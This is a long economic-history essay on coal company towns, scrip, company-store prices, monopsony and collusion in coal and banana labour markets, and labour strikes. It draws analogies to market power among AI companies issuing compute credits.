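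Store accounts show what a company gained from all its prices together. Fishback used the records of the Stonega Coke and Coal Company in Virginia, which employed about 1,400 men in 1915. Its stores made a net profit of 10 to 15 percent of sales from 1910 to 1915, and about 6 percent on average from 1916 to 1929. If the stores had only broken even, they could have cut prices by those percentages. Scarce labour cannot fully explain the fall in profits. The fall began when the First World War made miners scarce, which fits Fishback's finding that conditions varied with the labour market, but profits stayed low in the 1920s, when many mines were short of work.

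According to Boyd, the 1910 census of mines found that many companies lost money on mining and stayed in business by selling goods and services to their workers. Some owners therefore depended heavily on their stores, but this doesn't show how much workers lost overall. A company could have paid higher wages than its coal sales could cover and recovered the money at the store.

### Pay taken in scrip, and debt

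Fishback concludes that miners were generally not in debt to the store and did not receive all their pay in scrip. Boyd, summarising Fishback's work, adds that companies seldom let a debt run for more than two weeks.

Fishback reports that customers at Stonega used coupons or credit for 85 to 97 percent of what they bought at the company stores. This is a share of the stores' sales, not of wages, so it doesn't show that miners drew most of their pay in scrip. A miner who earned $50 and spent $25 at the store, all in scrip, made all his purchases there in scrip but drew only half his pay that way. Fishback points out that goods cost the same in scrip as in cash, so miners who could draw scrip had little reason to spend cash.

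A miner who drew no more than 60 percent of his pay in scrip, as most did, could still receive very little cash. The Flat Top miner paid $8.50 a month, or 30 percent of his earnings, for rent, the doctor, household coal and smithing. If his store purchases, including powder and oil, had taken another 60 percent, he would have had $2.90 left on payday. He would have stayed out of debt but had little to save or spend elsewhere.

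The figures also describe most miners, but the people most at risk of lasting debt were a minority, such as injured men and recruits who owed the company for their fare. Averages don't show how long these people stayed in debt.

Fishback argues that the discounts at which miners sold scrip don't show how much company stores overcharged. Miners often sold scrip for cash to pay for services the company did not offer, so a miner might accept 80 cents for a dollar of scrip even if the store's prices were fair.

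*Accounting for Coal Miners in West Virginia*, a paper for a regional accounting conference, reached the opposite conclusion from Fishback's. It used one coal company's accounts and found that the company had exploited its miners, as Corbin argued. Its abstract gives no figures for prices, debt or pay. It contrasts its evidence with Fishback's "macro economic data", but Fishback also used a company's accounts. The two companies may have treated their workers differently.

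### Incomes in company-town districts

A family could pay fair prices and still be poor if its wages were low. In his 1993 West Virginia University dissertation, *The economics of the coal company town*, Boyd tested whether miners earned less in districts where most of them lived in company towns. The Coal Commission had declined to compare living conditions across districts because it thought miners' habits differed too much. Boyd found that nearly 90 percent of the items in the commission's report were also sold in other districts, so he could build a common index of food prices.

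Boyd reports in a later encyclopedia article that food prices were as much as 15 percent lower in districts with few company towns, such as those in Illinois and Ohio. After adjusting for prices, he found that incomes in a district like Illinois were about 70 percent higher than in districts where company towns were common. Even if food there was the full 15 percent cheaper, incomes before that adjustment must have been about 45 percent higher, so most of the gap came from pay.

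This is the strongest evidence that company-town residents were worse off, but it does not show that company towns were the cause. Illinois miners had negotiated wages with their employers every year since a major strike in 1897–98, while many of West Virginia's mines were nonunion. The higher incomes in Illinois may therefore reflect the union's success. Boyd also had to adjust whole incomes by the price of food, which made up only about 30 percent of miners' budgets around Illinois. Data on other prices and on wages were missing, partly because a fire had destroyed some of the Commission's archives.

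In a second test, Boyd compared counties within West Virginia from 1901 to 1910. Where a few companies employed most of the workers, "trackmen" earned lower daily wages but miners did not. The trackmen were apparently boys and young men, and they may have had less choice of employer because many lived with their parents, though this is a guess. Miners earned less in southern counties than in northern ones, which suggests that men did not move freely enough to equalize wages even within one small state. In the later article, Boyd nonetheless concludes that company towns were less exploitative than many commentators had assumed.

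### Measuring an employer's power over wages

Economists measure monopsony power by the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage of its workforce that an employer would lose if it cut wages by 1 percent. In *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* (2002), Boal and Ransom give the standard result for an employer that sets the most profitable wage:

(product − wage) ÷ wage = 1 ÷ elasticity

"Product" here means what the last worker hired adds to the employer's revenue.

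Suppose a mine employs 100 men at $4 a day and the elasticity of labor supply is 2. To attract one more man, the mine has to raise wages by half a percent, or 2 cents, for everyone. The new man therefore costs $4 in wages and about $2 in raises for the others, so the mine stops hiring when another man would add less than $6 a day. The $2 gap between product and wage is 50 percent of the wage, so miners receive two-thirds of their product.

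If the elasticity is 10, the same mine needs to raise wages by only 0.4 cents to hire one more man, which costs it 40 cents a day. It keeps hiring until the last man adds $4.40 a day. The gap between what he adds and what he earns is 10 percent of the wage, so miners receive 91 percent of their product.

Boal (1995), in *Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining*, estimated these elasticities from county data on nonunion West Virginia mines between 1897 and 1932. A mine that cut wages by 1 percent would have lost at least 2 percent of its men within the year and most of them eventually. An operator who considered only the current year could have opened a gap of up to 50 percent, but one who planned ahead would have kept the gap smaller because he would have lost far more men later.

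Boal combined the two effects in a weighted average. For example, a mine that gave 10 percent weight to this year's figure of 50 percent and 90 percent weight to a long-run figure close to zero would choose a gap of about 5 percent. Boal and Ransom report about the same result from his data, if employers discounted the future by no more than 10 percent a year. An owner who expected to close the mine soon would have gained more from a wage cut.

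Rubens (2024), in *Labor Market Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption*, found that coal firms in Illinois had more scope to keep wages low between 1884 and 1902. A single firm owned all the mines in 42 percent of coal-mining villages. The average village was 7.4 miles from the next, and most had no passenger train service, so changing employer usually meant moving house. The firms did not pay for miners' housing, so any power they had over wages did not depend on being landlords.

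Rubens used data on every bituminous coal mine in Illinois at two-year intervals. He used changes in the international price of coal, which affected demand for Illinois coal, to estimate how much more mines had to pay to hire more men. He estimated a labor supply elasticity of 3.8 for skilled miners. If the mines had set wages on their own, the value of the miners' product would have exceeded their wages by 26 percent, so miners would have received 79 percent of what they produced. The true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 7.

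The mines negotiated wages with a union. Rubens estimates that employers took a third of the gains from mining in 1890 and almost half in 1902. If those shares reflect the employers' bargaining strength, the gap was about 9 percent of wages in 1890 and at most 13 percent in 1902, by his approximation.

Coal output after the 1897–98 strike gives some support to the idea that the mines had been holding wages down. A mine with monopsony power hires too few men because hiring more would mean raising everyone's pay. If a strike wins a higher wage for everyone, the mine no longer saves money by keeping its workforce small and may produce more coal. Output at the mines where men had struck rose by 27 percent relative to other mines. But it may already have been growing faster there, so the strike might not have caused the whole increase.

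### Collusion in the Belgian coalfields

Employers can also hold wages down by cooperating. *Colluding Against Workers* (Delabastita and Rubens, 2024) studies 227 coal firms in the Belgian provinces of Liège and Namur from 1845 to 1913. Most miners lived near their work, and many mines were within reach of industrial cities. An average of 60 coal firms a year operated in the Liège basin.

Twenty-seven Liège coal firms formed a legal cartel in July 1897. It limited how much coal each member could sell and fined firms 50 francs for every extra ton, about five times the price of coal. It set no limits on wages or employment, but firms that produced less coal needed fewer miners, so wages could fall.

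To separate collusion from other causes of low pay, Delabastita and Rubens estimated the gap between what labour was worth to firms and what they paid for it in two ways. The first used only data on firms' output and spending. A 1 percent increase in labour raised coal output by about 0.70 percent, and a 1 percent increase in materials, such as explosives, raised it by 0.22 percent. A firm with no power over the price of either would therefore spend about 3.15 francs on labour for every franc on materials. The median firm spent about 1.87, which implies that labour was worth 1.68 times what the firm paid for it. This method assumes that firms bought materials at competitive prices, but it assumes nothing about how they set wages.

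For the second estimate, Delabastita and Rubens calculated how large the gap would be with and without collusion. They measured how local wages changed with employment, using the coal boom of 1871–75 and the cartel's cuts in output. To raise employment in a municipality by 1 percent, firms together had to raise wages by about 1 percent. If the firms acted as a single employer, the gap would be about 100 percent of the wage. If they acted separately, each would consider only the raises for its own workers, so the gap at a firm with a tenth of the local workforce would be about 10 percent.

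The actual gap shows where a firm stood between these limits. If the firm with a tenth of the workforce had a gap of 50 percent, it would be 44 percent of the way from no collusion to full collusion. Before 1900 the median firm was usually between no collusion and halfway, and the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no collusion in any of those years. After 1900 it moved to the level of full collusion. In the main version of their model, Delabastita and Rubens could rule out no collusion at the 10 percent significance level from 1901 onwards, except in 1903, but in a version with an extra assumption about production, they could do so only from 1908.

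Delabastita and Rubens estimate that the Belgian coal cartel reduced both wages and employment by 6 to 17 percent compared with how firms had behaved before. The lower figure assumes that Belgian firms could not affect the price of coal, and they think it is closer to the truth. They estimate a reduction of 10 to 25 percent compared with no collusion at all.

New machinery might also have lowered labour's share of costs, but the narrow seams around Liège were unsuitable for coal-cutting machines, and investment did not surge after 1897. The time it took miners to find other jobs could help explain a gap throughout the period, but not a sudden increase. The increase after the cartel formed is therefore the most convincing result. The estimates for the whole period are less certain because their average and median are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

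Belgian miners were free to change employers, and more than half of Liège's coal workers changed workplaces 10 to 24 times in their careers. Fishback cites high turnover in American mines as evidence of competition, but frequent moves are weak evidence if employers set wages together. An average Liège or Namur firm faced a labor supply elasticity of about 10, which would suggest a gap of only 10 percent between wages and the value an additional worker added if firms set wages separately.

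| Study | Place and period | Gap as a share of the wage | Share of product paid in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boal | Nonunion West Virginia, 1897–1932 | About 5 percent at most | 95 percent or more |
| Rubens | Illinois, 1884–1902 | 26 percent if mines set wages alone | 79 percent |
| Delabastita and Rubens | Liège and Namur, 1845 to the 1870s | About 50 percent | About two-thirds |
| Delabastita and Rubens | Liège and Namur, after 1900 | More than 100 percent | Less than half |

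### Why the studies disagree

The findings disagree partly because they cover different places and periods. Illinois miners did best in Boyd's comparison for the early 1920s, but Rubens found that Illinois mines had considerable power over wages before 1902. Both could be right, because the miners' union grew stronger in between. The difference suggests that a strong union could matter more to miners' pay than who owned their houses.

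The union may also have raised wages at nonunion mines. A West Virginia owner who wanted to keep organisers out had a reason to match union wages, even if few of his miners would have left over a pay cut. Historians who looked only at his wages might then attribute them to competition between mines, when they were partly a response to the union.

Averages can also hide the worst places. If a county has 20 mines of equal size, and the gap is 2 percent of wages at 18 mines along a railway and 40 percent at two remote ones, the county's average gap is only 5.8 percent, although a tenth of its miners are badly underpaid. Boal's data are averages of this kind, so his result is compatible with severe exploitation in a few isolated camps.

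Surviving records may make conditions look better than they were. Stonega left decades of accounts because it stayed in business that long, whereas a badly run camp that closed after a few years was less likely to leave any. Fishback argues that Stonega was fairly typical, and the Coal Commission's ratings support him. The Commission ranked one Stonega community 67th and another 210th out of 349 company communities. But the ratings covered living conditions in the early 1920s and do not show whether Stonega's store prices were typical.

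Records from individual camps could settle much of the dispute. Historians would need the company store's prices, the nearest independent shop's prices and the cost of freight. For the same mines and years, they would also need each miner's earnings, days worked, rent, deductions and cash received, along with the mine's output and the price of its coal. Large companies often set up their stores as separate corporations, according to e-WV, so the mine's books alone might miss the store's profits.

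The most informative cases would be camps where residents gained alternatives, such as when a road or a rival mine opened nearby. If store prices then fell or wages rose, the company had probably been using its power to overcharge or underpay residents. If neither changed, the need to attract workers had probably already limited that power. Letters and minutes from mine owners' associations would help show whether neighbouring companies had agreed on pay.

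### Competition and collusion among AI owners

In the hypothetical AI economy, whether the few AI owners competed or cooperated could matter more than how many there were. Around Liège, an agreement among 27 firms pushed pay down to about the level a single employer would have chosen.

American baseball is a similar case with far fewer employers. Until 1976, a clause in players' contracts tied each player to one team, so teams did not compete for players. Boal and Ransom report estimates that players received less than half of what they added to their teams' revenue, and perhaps as little as a seventh. After the clause ended, experienced players could negotiate with other teams, and by 1989 the gap between pay and added revenue had fallen close to zero. The same small group of teams still employed the best players, but the teams now had to bid against one another.

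Under the Belgian formula, if three equal AI owners employed everyone in a labour market like Liège's and acted separately, the gap would be about 33 percent of wages. With ten owners it would be about 10 percent. If the owners colluded, it would be about 100 percent, whether there were three or ten. The same logic applies to companies that sell to households, except that the result depends on how easily customers can go without the product.

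AI owners could harm their customers without agreeing on prices. The Liège cartel restricted only coal sales, and wages fell as a result. If AI owners agreed to limit computing capacity, they could similarly reduce what each credit would buy. Published prices would help customers compare companies, but they would also help the companies notice when one of them broke an agreement. Such agreements are generally illegal today, so it would be harder to enforce them openly, as the cartel did with fines.

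The Liège coal cartel raised its price to that of imported coal but no higher, because buyers would have switched to imports. Open-weight models could limit AI prices in the same way, as long as people could run them on machines that the colluding companies did not control.

Even competing employers would not pay a worker more than the cost of a machine that could replace him. In the mine with an elasticity of 10, the last man hired earned $4 a day. If a machine could do his job for $1 a day, he could expect at most $1, however many mines were hiring.

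## Could people take their earnings elsewhere, or leave?

A miner who disliked the company store's prices could sell his scrip for cash, shop elsewhere or move away. Having one of these options did not guarantee the others. A family might live near an independent shop but have no cash to spend there, or be free to leave but unable to pay the train fare.

### Selling scrip for cash

Whether it paid to sell scrip depended on two numbers: the fraction *m* by which the company store's prices exceeded those of other shops, and the discount *d* at which scrip sold. A dollar of scrip spent at the store bought goods that would have cost 1 ÷ (1 + *m*) dollars elsewhere. The same dollar brought 1 − *d* in cash. If the cost of travel is ignored,

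value of a scrip dollar = the larger of 1 ÷ (1 + *m*) and 1 − *d*

Suppose a scrip dollar sells for 80 cents in cash. If the company store charges 10 percent more than other shops, a scrip dollar buys goods there that would cost 91 cents elsewhere, so the family does better by spending it at the store. If the store charges 25 percent more, the scrip is worth 80 cents either way. Above 25 percent, the family does better by selling the scrip. If nobody can sell scrip, the family's loss is no longer limited to 20 cents per scrip dollar. A store that charged double would cut the value of a scrip dollar to 50 cents, and the family would have to accept it.

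Travel costs let a company store charge more before families do better by shopping elsewhere. If the store charges 40 percent more than shops in town, $10 of scrip buys goods that would cost $7.14 in town. A family could instead sell the scrip for $8 in cash and shop there, which would leave them better off after a 50-cent fare, with $7.50 to spend, but worse off after a $1 fare, with only $7.

The Coal Commission found that company stores in southern West Virginia charged 4.2 percent more than their competitors. A scrip dollar therefore bought goods worth 96 cents elsewhere, so nobody would have saved money on groceries by selling it for 80 cents in cash and shopping at another store. Resale cannot explain why the stores' prices were so close to their competitors', because at a resale price of 80 cents they could have charged up to 25 percent more before workers gained by selling their scrip.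 Competition from shops that took cash, or competition for workers, is a better explanation.

People sold scrip at a loss because they wanted things the store did not sell. Timberlake's example in the FEE essay is liquor, which company stores avoided selling because it made workers less reliable. Miners paid in scrip had to do without anything the company store lacked, according to History Matters, unless they could find a buyer for the scrip.

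The formula also treats the discount as fixed, but the price a buyer would pay for scrip depended on what it could buy. A buyer who could spend it only at the company store would not pay more than the goods there were worth to him. If the store raised its prices from 25 percent to 50 percent above those elsewhere, a scrip dollar would buy only goods that cost 67 cents elsewhere, and its resale price would fall to 67 cents or less. The increase would therefore hurt the miner whether he spent the scrip or sold it.

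Resale therefore limited overcharging only if the buyer could exchange the scrip for ordinary money or spend it at a shop with lower prices. Some buyers could. Timberlake says liquor sellers took scrip at a discount because redeeming it for ordinary money was costly, which implies it was possible. Companies often advertised that only the worker who first received scrip could redeem it, but Timberlake doubts they could have enforced this for metal tokens.

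### Why an issuer might forbid resale

A company might restrict the resale of its scrip simply to make more money, so limits on who could redeem scrip do not by themselves show that companies wanted to control their workers. *Redeemable Platform Currencies* (You and Rogoff, 2019) models an online platform, such as Amazon or Uber, that sells tokens to its customers in advance. Each token buys a dollar's worth of goods on the platform, and the platform does not exchange tokens for cash. The platform can earn more on its money than customers can on theirs, so it can sell tokens for less than a dollar and still gain.

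Suppose a customer has a probability *p* of needing something from the platform in any month, and values a dollar received next month at *β* dollars today. A single token is then worth

*q* = *βp* ÷ [1 − *β*(1 − *p*)]

If the platform sells each customer *M* tokens at one price, that price cannot exceed the value of the token the customer will use last. You and Rogoff show that the price is

- *q*<sup>*M*</sup> if customers cannot trade tokens, and
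- *q* × *β*<sup>(*M* − 1)/*p*</sup> if they can.

For example, if *p* is 10 percent, *β* is 0.99 and each customer buys ten tokens, the platform can charge about 38 cents per token if customers can't trade them and 37 cents if they can. Trading lowers the price because customers have less reason to stock up at the start if they can buy spare tokens from each other later. The platform also receives cash later, because a frequent user who has run out buys someone else's unused tokens instead of paying the platform.

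A difference of one cent is a weak reason to ban trading, but bulk discounts may be a stronger one. A platform can charge customers less per token when they buy more, but if customers could trade tokens, some would buy in bulk and resell to the others.

The advantage of banning trade disappears if the platform keeps selling new tokens to replace the ones customers have used. A platform might also prefer tradable tokens if people found them useful enough as money elsewhere. The published version of the paper (Rogoff and You 2023) keeps this exception. *Market Power and Loyalty Redeemable Token Design* (Rogoff 2024) extends the argument to loyalty points, such as air miles, that customers receive with a purchase. In its model, issuers again earn more by forbidding trade, even though customers would pay more for points they could trade. Data from airline and hotel programmes fit the model's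 predictions.

A ban on selling coal scrip therefore does not by itself show that a company wanted to control its workers. But a miner who received scrip had already done the work, while the platform's customers choose to buy tokens and can pay in dollars instead. A ban would have made the miner's wages less valuable to him, whatever the company's motive.

An AI company that gave its credits away would have a similar reason to forbid resale. Suppose it gives a million people $100 of credits a month, and they use half. If the unused credits expire, the company never has to supply the other $50 million of services. But if people can sell them, businesses that now pay the company in cash might buy them at a discount instead, and the company could lose up to $50 million in sales each month. A company that let people resell their share of compute, as Altman has proposed, would give up this advantage.

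### Reaching another shop

Cash helped a family only if they could get to a shop that took it. Cars made this much easier. A trip to town that had taken Gladys Lowe's mother all day by train might take a few hours by road, and company stores became scarcer as miners bought cars. This decline fits both the control view, because the stores lost customers who had had no choice, and Fishback's view, because families no longer needed a store in the camp.

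Cars also made it easier to change jobs. A miner who drove to work could change mines without moving, unless he rented his home from the company. Company tenants could drive to other stores, but they still risked losing their homes if they quit.

### Leaving the company

Miners changed jobs often. Marketplace's *In a company town, how much power does the company have* (2024) cites a 1923 report that found miners from company towns quit at twice the rate of workers in other industries, but Fishback's figures show about the same turnover in coal mining as in smaller manufacturing firms. Either comparison makes it unlikely that debt or company housing trapped most miners.

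High turnover does not show that miners found anything better. People leave bad jobs more often than good ones, and many of these men went from one company town to another. Some wanted to go home but could not afford to, such as the miners from Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania, who took work farther west at Krebs in 1890. They lived in small huts there and had to work alongside strike-breakers.

Workers who stayed could still affect whether others came. Caplan points out in Bet On It that a company would struggle to recruit if its workers wrote home that life there was terrible. This would have protected miners best when companies were hiring. Timberlake thinks a miner would have moved if the store's prices reduced the real value of his pay. But moving to another mine was little help in the 1930s, when, as Timberlake accepts, the decline of the whole industry hurt miners and owners alike.

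The law could also restrict movement when other employers did want the workers. After the Civil War, Southern states fined employers for "enticement", which meant offering a job to someone already under contract. These fines could keep a worker in place without anyone punishing him for leaving. Suresh Naidu's *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (2010) found that a 10 percent increase in the fine, about $13, made Black sharecroppers 12 percent less likely to move. It also reduced how much Black workers' pay rose with experience.

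Until 1875, British workers could be criminally prosecuted for breaking an employment contract. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, found that prosecutions rose when demand for textiles, iron or coal increased, so employers used the law most when workers had the best chance of higher pay elsewhere. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties where prosecutions had been more common. Wages there also began to vary more with demand, and Naidu and Yuchtman suggest that workers had previously accepted lower wages partly in return for steadier ones.

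These findings limit Fishback's argument that scarce labour protected workers. A West Virginia mine owner who was short of men might cut his store's prices to attract them, but a British employer before 1875 could instead prosecute the men who left.

### United Fruit in Costa Rica

The United Fruit Company, an American banana grower, held large estates in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984. It was the only employer on them, required its workers to live there, and provided houses, shops, schools and hospitals. *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022) found that living standards were higher on the company's land than just outside it, and stayed higher after the company left. The detailed figures here are from an earlier draft of the paper (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020).

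Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten studied a stretch of United Fruit's land boundary that Costa Rica's legislature redrew in 1904 to settle a dispute. United Fruit had chosen areas that suited it, so simply comparing company land with other land would be misleading. The new line roughly followed the Reventazón River. Where a plot lay across the river, the whole plot went to one side, which saved the government the cost of expropriating part of it. The two sides had a similar elevation, slope and temperature, and hardly anyone had lived there before the company arrived. The law also prohibited selling the government's side back to the company.

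They compared households within five kilometres of this line, using 8,786 household records from the censuses of 1973, 1984, 2000 and 2011. Most of these censuses had no question about income, so they counted a household as poor if it fell short in housing, sanitation, education or consumption. They estimated consumption from how many people in the household had an income and how much schooling they had.

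| Measure | Average for all households | Difference on company land |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate housing | 17.6% | −9.5 percentage points |
| Inadequate sanitation | 6.0% | −1.6 points (not statistically significant) |
| Inadequate education | 23.5% | −5.7 points |
| Inadequate consumption | 20.0% | −5.9 points |
| Poor (at least one of these) | 48.1% | −12.4 points |

In 1973, while the company was still operating, households on its land were 29 percent less likely to be poor than households across the boundary. By 2011, a little over half of that gap had closed. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten found no significant difference across imaginary boundaries drawn two kilometres to either side of the real one, so the gap appears only at the real boundary. Better-educated newcomers do not explain the gap, because people who moved to the company's land had less schooling than those who moved to the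 other side.

The most likely explanation is the company's spending on its workers. From 1947 to 1963, it spent an average of 23 percent more per pupil than the government did. Between 1907 and 1917, its hospitals spent more than twice as much per patient on workers and their families as on other patients.

United Fruit spent this money partly to keep workers, according to its own reports. Coffee growers paid well at harvest time, and banana workers often left. In 1923 a superintendent estimated that labourers in one division stayed less than two months on average. The medical department's 1925 report recommended schools, gardens and entertainment for workers' families, and said "we must take an interest in our people" to keep them.

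Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten tested whether workers' other options mattered by measuring how suitable the land around each company district was for growing coffee. A one-percentage-point increase in their measure was associated with a 2.8-point lower chance that a household in the district was poor in 2000 or 2011. They call the calculation "heroic" and treat it as suggestive. They lacked the detailed data needed to compare company spending between districts, and living near coffee farms may have helped people in other ways, including after United Fruit left.

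They also built a model of the Costa Rican economy to estimate what would have happened if workers had been less free to move. In the model, the company raised national welfare by 2.9 percent. If workers had been half as mobile, the company would have lowered welfare by 6 percent, because it could have kept them while offering less. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the published article also concludes that the company invested more where workers were more mobile.

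Colombia fits the same explanation. Soldiers there stopped United Fruit's workers from forming unions or leaving the plantations around Santa Marta and Ciénaga, which are now among the country's poorest cities. But Colombia and Costa Rica differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison across the boundary.

Black residents of Costa Rica lived mainly near the Caribbean, and restrictions kept them from moving to the Pacific coast. They also seem to have gained less from the company. According to *Supplement to "Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development"* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022), households on former company land in 2000 and 2011 had on average 0.21 fewer of the four problems than households outside it. For households with a Black member, the difference was about 0.04. The restrictions may explain this, though other discrimination could have contributed.

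The company competed for workers largely by offering services they could not take with them. In the model, an employer with monopsony power keeps wages low and spends more on local services, while an employer without it pays mostly in wages. A worker who left for a coffee farm could take his saved wages, but his children lost their places at the company school. The services made people better off and also made it harder to leave, so they can be used to support both the competition view and the control view.

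The study shows that people on the company's land lived better than their neighbours, but not that they lived better than they would have if United Fruit had paid them the same money in cash and the government had run the schools.

### Leaving an AI supplier

In the hypothetical AI economy, the three ways out would be selling credits, switching to another supplier and living without AI-made goods. Today's credits generally stay in one account, so holders cannot sell them, but they can still pay for food and rent in dollars. If people lived on such credits, the conversion formula would not limit what the issuer could charge.

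Permission to resell credits would give holders only limited protection, because a buyer who could spend them only with the issuer would offer less whenever the issuer raised its prices, as with scrip that only the company store accepted. A right to redeem credits for a fixed number of dollars would protect holders better, as long as the issuer could pay. *Token Adoption*, a paper on private currencies, notes that evidence on the effects of redemption policy is rare.

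For people who can pay in dollars, switching suppliers is the most realistic exit in 2026. Xing (2026) argues in *AI Token Futures Market* that AI tokens from models of similar ability are interchangeable, like crude oil from different places. But Xing also says that suppliers' prices for equivalent tokens can differ more than tenfold, and attributes this to brands, differences in service and the effort of comparing suppliers. Such a gap would be hard to sustain unless some customers found it hard to switch or did not consider the products equivalent.

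Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so people can leave an AI company entirely. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. A household that wanted help with letters or a tax return would lose little by using one, but a business whose competitors had the newest model might lose more.

A downloaded model still needs a machine to run on. Xing describes the supply of AI tokens as

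supply = (hardware efficiency × algorithm efficiency ÷ energy cost) × investment

Downloading a model gives a household a better algorithm but does not give it chips or cheap electricity. Nvidia alone has more than 80 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, by Xing's figures. Data centres also need land with a large power supply.

An AI company could weaken this exit by owning the machines that people rent to run open-weight models. Suppose its closed model costs $5 per million tokens, and a household can run an open-weight model on rented machines for $3. If the company raises its price to $8 and someone else owns the machines, the household can switch and pay less than before. But if the company owns them, it can also raise the rent until the open-weight model costs $7. The household can still switch, but it will pay more than the original $5.

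It would also be harder for everyone to leave at once than for one household to leave alone. Xing estimates that a new data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build and that expanding chip production takes about two years. If millions of customers left a large supplier in the same month, they would compete for whatever machines were free, many of which might belong to the supplier they had just left.

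The remaining way to leave would be to live without AI-made goods. A household with land could grow some of its own food, and people could buy from one another. Coffee farms in Costa Rica gave banana workers an alternative because they offered wages, but people outside the AI owners' system would need land, energy and customers of their own. If the owners also held most of the land, or could outbid everyone else for it, few people could live this way.

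Coffee farms also helped the workers who stayed with United Fruit, because the company needed their labor and had to improve its offer to keep them. An AI owner that needed neither a household's work nor its money would have no such reason to improve its credits, so being able to live without the credits would help only the people who left.

Researchers could measure how easily customers could leave by offering randomly chosen customers different sums to use a rival supplier for a month. If most people refused to leave a $50-a-month service for less than $200, the supplier would have a lot of room to raise its prices. Researchers could also record how many customers left after a price rise, where they went and how many came back.

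If issuers allowed people to trade credits, a steady resale discount of 5 percent would mean that holders could turn them into money cheaply. If the discount widened each time the issuer raised its prices, resale would not be protecting holders from the increase. For open-weight models, the most useful figures would be the amount and price of computing capacity that people could rent from companies that did not sell AI models.

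## What residents had to bargain with

People who stayed in a company town could still try to change the terms they lived under. They could strike when the company most needed their work, but they needed an organisation to keep everyone out at the same time. They could seek outside allies, such as a national union or the federal government. Where they could vote, they could help choose the sheriffs, judges and governors who decided which side the police took in a strike. That decision often settled the strike, even when the employer could not do without the workers.

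### The Louisiana sugar strike of 1887

Sugar workers had unusual power for a few weeks each autumn, because the planter lost the crop if they did not bring in the cane before the frost (64 Parishes, *Thibodaux Massacre*). They could also organise more easily than sharecroppers on scattered farms. Scott (2010), in *'Stubborn and Disposed to Stand Their Ground'*, describes them living side by side in rows of cabins and working in gangs, a system planters had kept from slavery because it let them supervise everyone closely.

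In January 1887 a crowd of strikers walked along the levee to Mary Plantation and told its field hands that they would not work for 60 cents a day. The hands stopped work at once. Workers often received this wage as a credit slip for the company store. In October the Knights of Labor, a national organisation with Black and white members, asked planters for better wages, extra pay for night work and an end to scrip. Junius Bailey, a schoolteacher born into slavery, and others signed the letter to local planters, inviting anyone who thought the demand excessive to explain why. For harvest shifts of 12 to 16 hours, workers wanted $1.25 a day instead of $1, according to a Black newspaper's report reprinted in Who Built America?'s *Louisiana Knights of Labor*.

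The planters refused to negotiate, and about 10,000 workers stopped work on 1 November. One planter was sure the workers would lose because they were "dependent on the planters for their living". The governor, a planter himself, sent the state militia, which evicted strikers' families from the plantation cabins. Planters could then give the cabins to strikebreakers from out of state.

Many of the evicted families took refuge in the town of Thibodaux. DeSantis (2017), in *Tracing an Atrocity*, uses court papers and pension files to reconstruct what followed. By about 20 November most of the militia had left, and some strikers elsewhere had reached agreements and gone back to work. The plantations next to Thibodaux were still idle, and their owners feared that a freeze would destroy the cane. A local judge, Taylor Beattie, backed a committee of armed white volunteers who sealed the roads into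 town. Before dawn on 23 November, someone shot and wounded two of the volunteers. White mobs then went through the town shooting Black residents for more than two hours.

Jack Conrad, a Black veteran of the Union army who was not on strike, later told a federal pension examiner that 50 or 60 white men had come to his house and opened fire. They hit him four times and killed his son Grant, a field hand who had walked off his job. DeSantis estimates that 30 to 60 people died, while 64 Parishes gives a range of 35 to 300. Nobody tried to organise Louisiana's sugar workers again until 1950.

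The strikers had chosen the moment when planters needed them most. That gave planters a reason to negotiate, but also a reason to use force while the cane was still standing. Their choice depended partly on how much they risked by using force, which by 1887 was very little.

During Reconstruction, the years after the Civil War when federal troops remained in the South, voters in the sugar parishes (Louisiana's counties) elected Black legislators and a Black sheriff. Benjamin Lewis, another schoolteacher, led a state militia company with many Black members, which drilled on the common in Thibodaux. In the election of November 1876, one polling place apparently opened inside a plantation's sugarhouse at three in the morning, and 86 Black workers voted there. Scott cites the historian John Rodrigue's argument that planters held back from the worst violence against Black voters because they feared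 disrupting the harvest. The workers' economic power may therefore have helped to protect their political power for a time.

The Democrats who took over the state government in 1877 disbanded Lewis's company, and the new militia was apparently all white. Scott reports that when sugar workers in Terrebonne Parish struck over a wage cut in January 1874, a hostile newspaper named two Black local officials among the leaders. The struggles of that period ended inconclusively, but workers blocked some wage cuts. In 1887 the governor, the judge and the militia all opposed the strikers. The earlier strikes were smaller and less organised, so the change of government does not fully explain why the 1887 strikers fared worse, but it left them with nobody in authority to protect them.

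### The West Virginia mine wars

West Virginia miners fought a longer conflict over similar demands. In April 1912, miners along Paint Creek and Cabin Creek went on strike for recognition of their union, the United Mine Workers of America. According to e-WV, both sides knew recognition would mean the end of company houses, stores and guards. *West Virginia's mine wars, 1920-1921* lists demands that include alternatives to the company store, accurate scales for weighing coal and an end to mine guards.

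The companies brought in private guards from the Baldwin-Felts Detective Agency to evict strikers' families. The families moved into tents, where the guards tried to make life as unpleasant as possible. State troops also arrived, and the strike lasted until July 1913, according to the National Park Service's *Introduction to the West Virginia Mine Wars*. Coal left underground doesn't spoil, so a mine owner could wait much longer than a planter with ripe cane. The miners had to hold out for months, and the tents made that possible, since a family that had already lost its house had less to fear from staying on strike.

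In 1920 the companies again evicted families who had joined the union. The National Park Service's *Matewan Massacre* reports that the companies also hired Baldwin-Felts guards to clear a tent camp, though the guards had no legal authority to do so. This time the miners had the local government on their side. On 19 May, thirteen armed agents came to Matewan to carry out evictions. The town's police chief, Sid Hatfield, and its mayor, Cabell Testerman, tried to arrest them on the grounds that the evictions were unlawful. The gunfight that followed killed seven agents, two miners and the mayor, according to Clio's *West Virginia Mine Wars Heritage Trail*.

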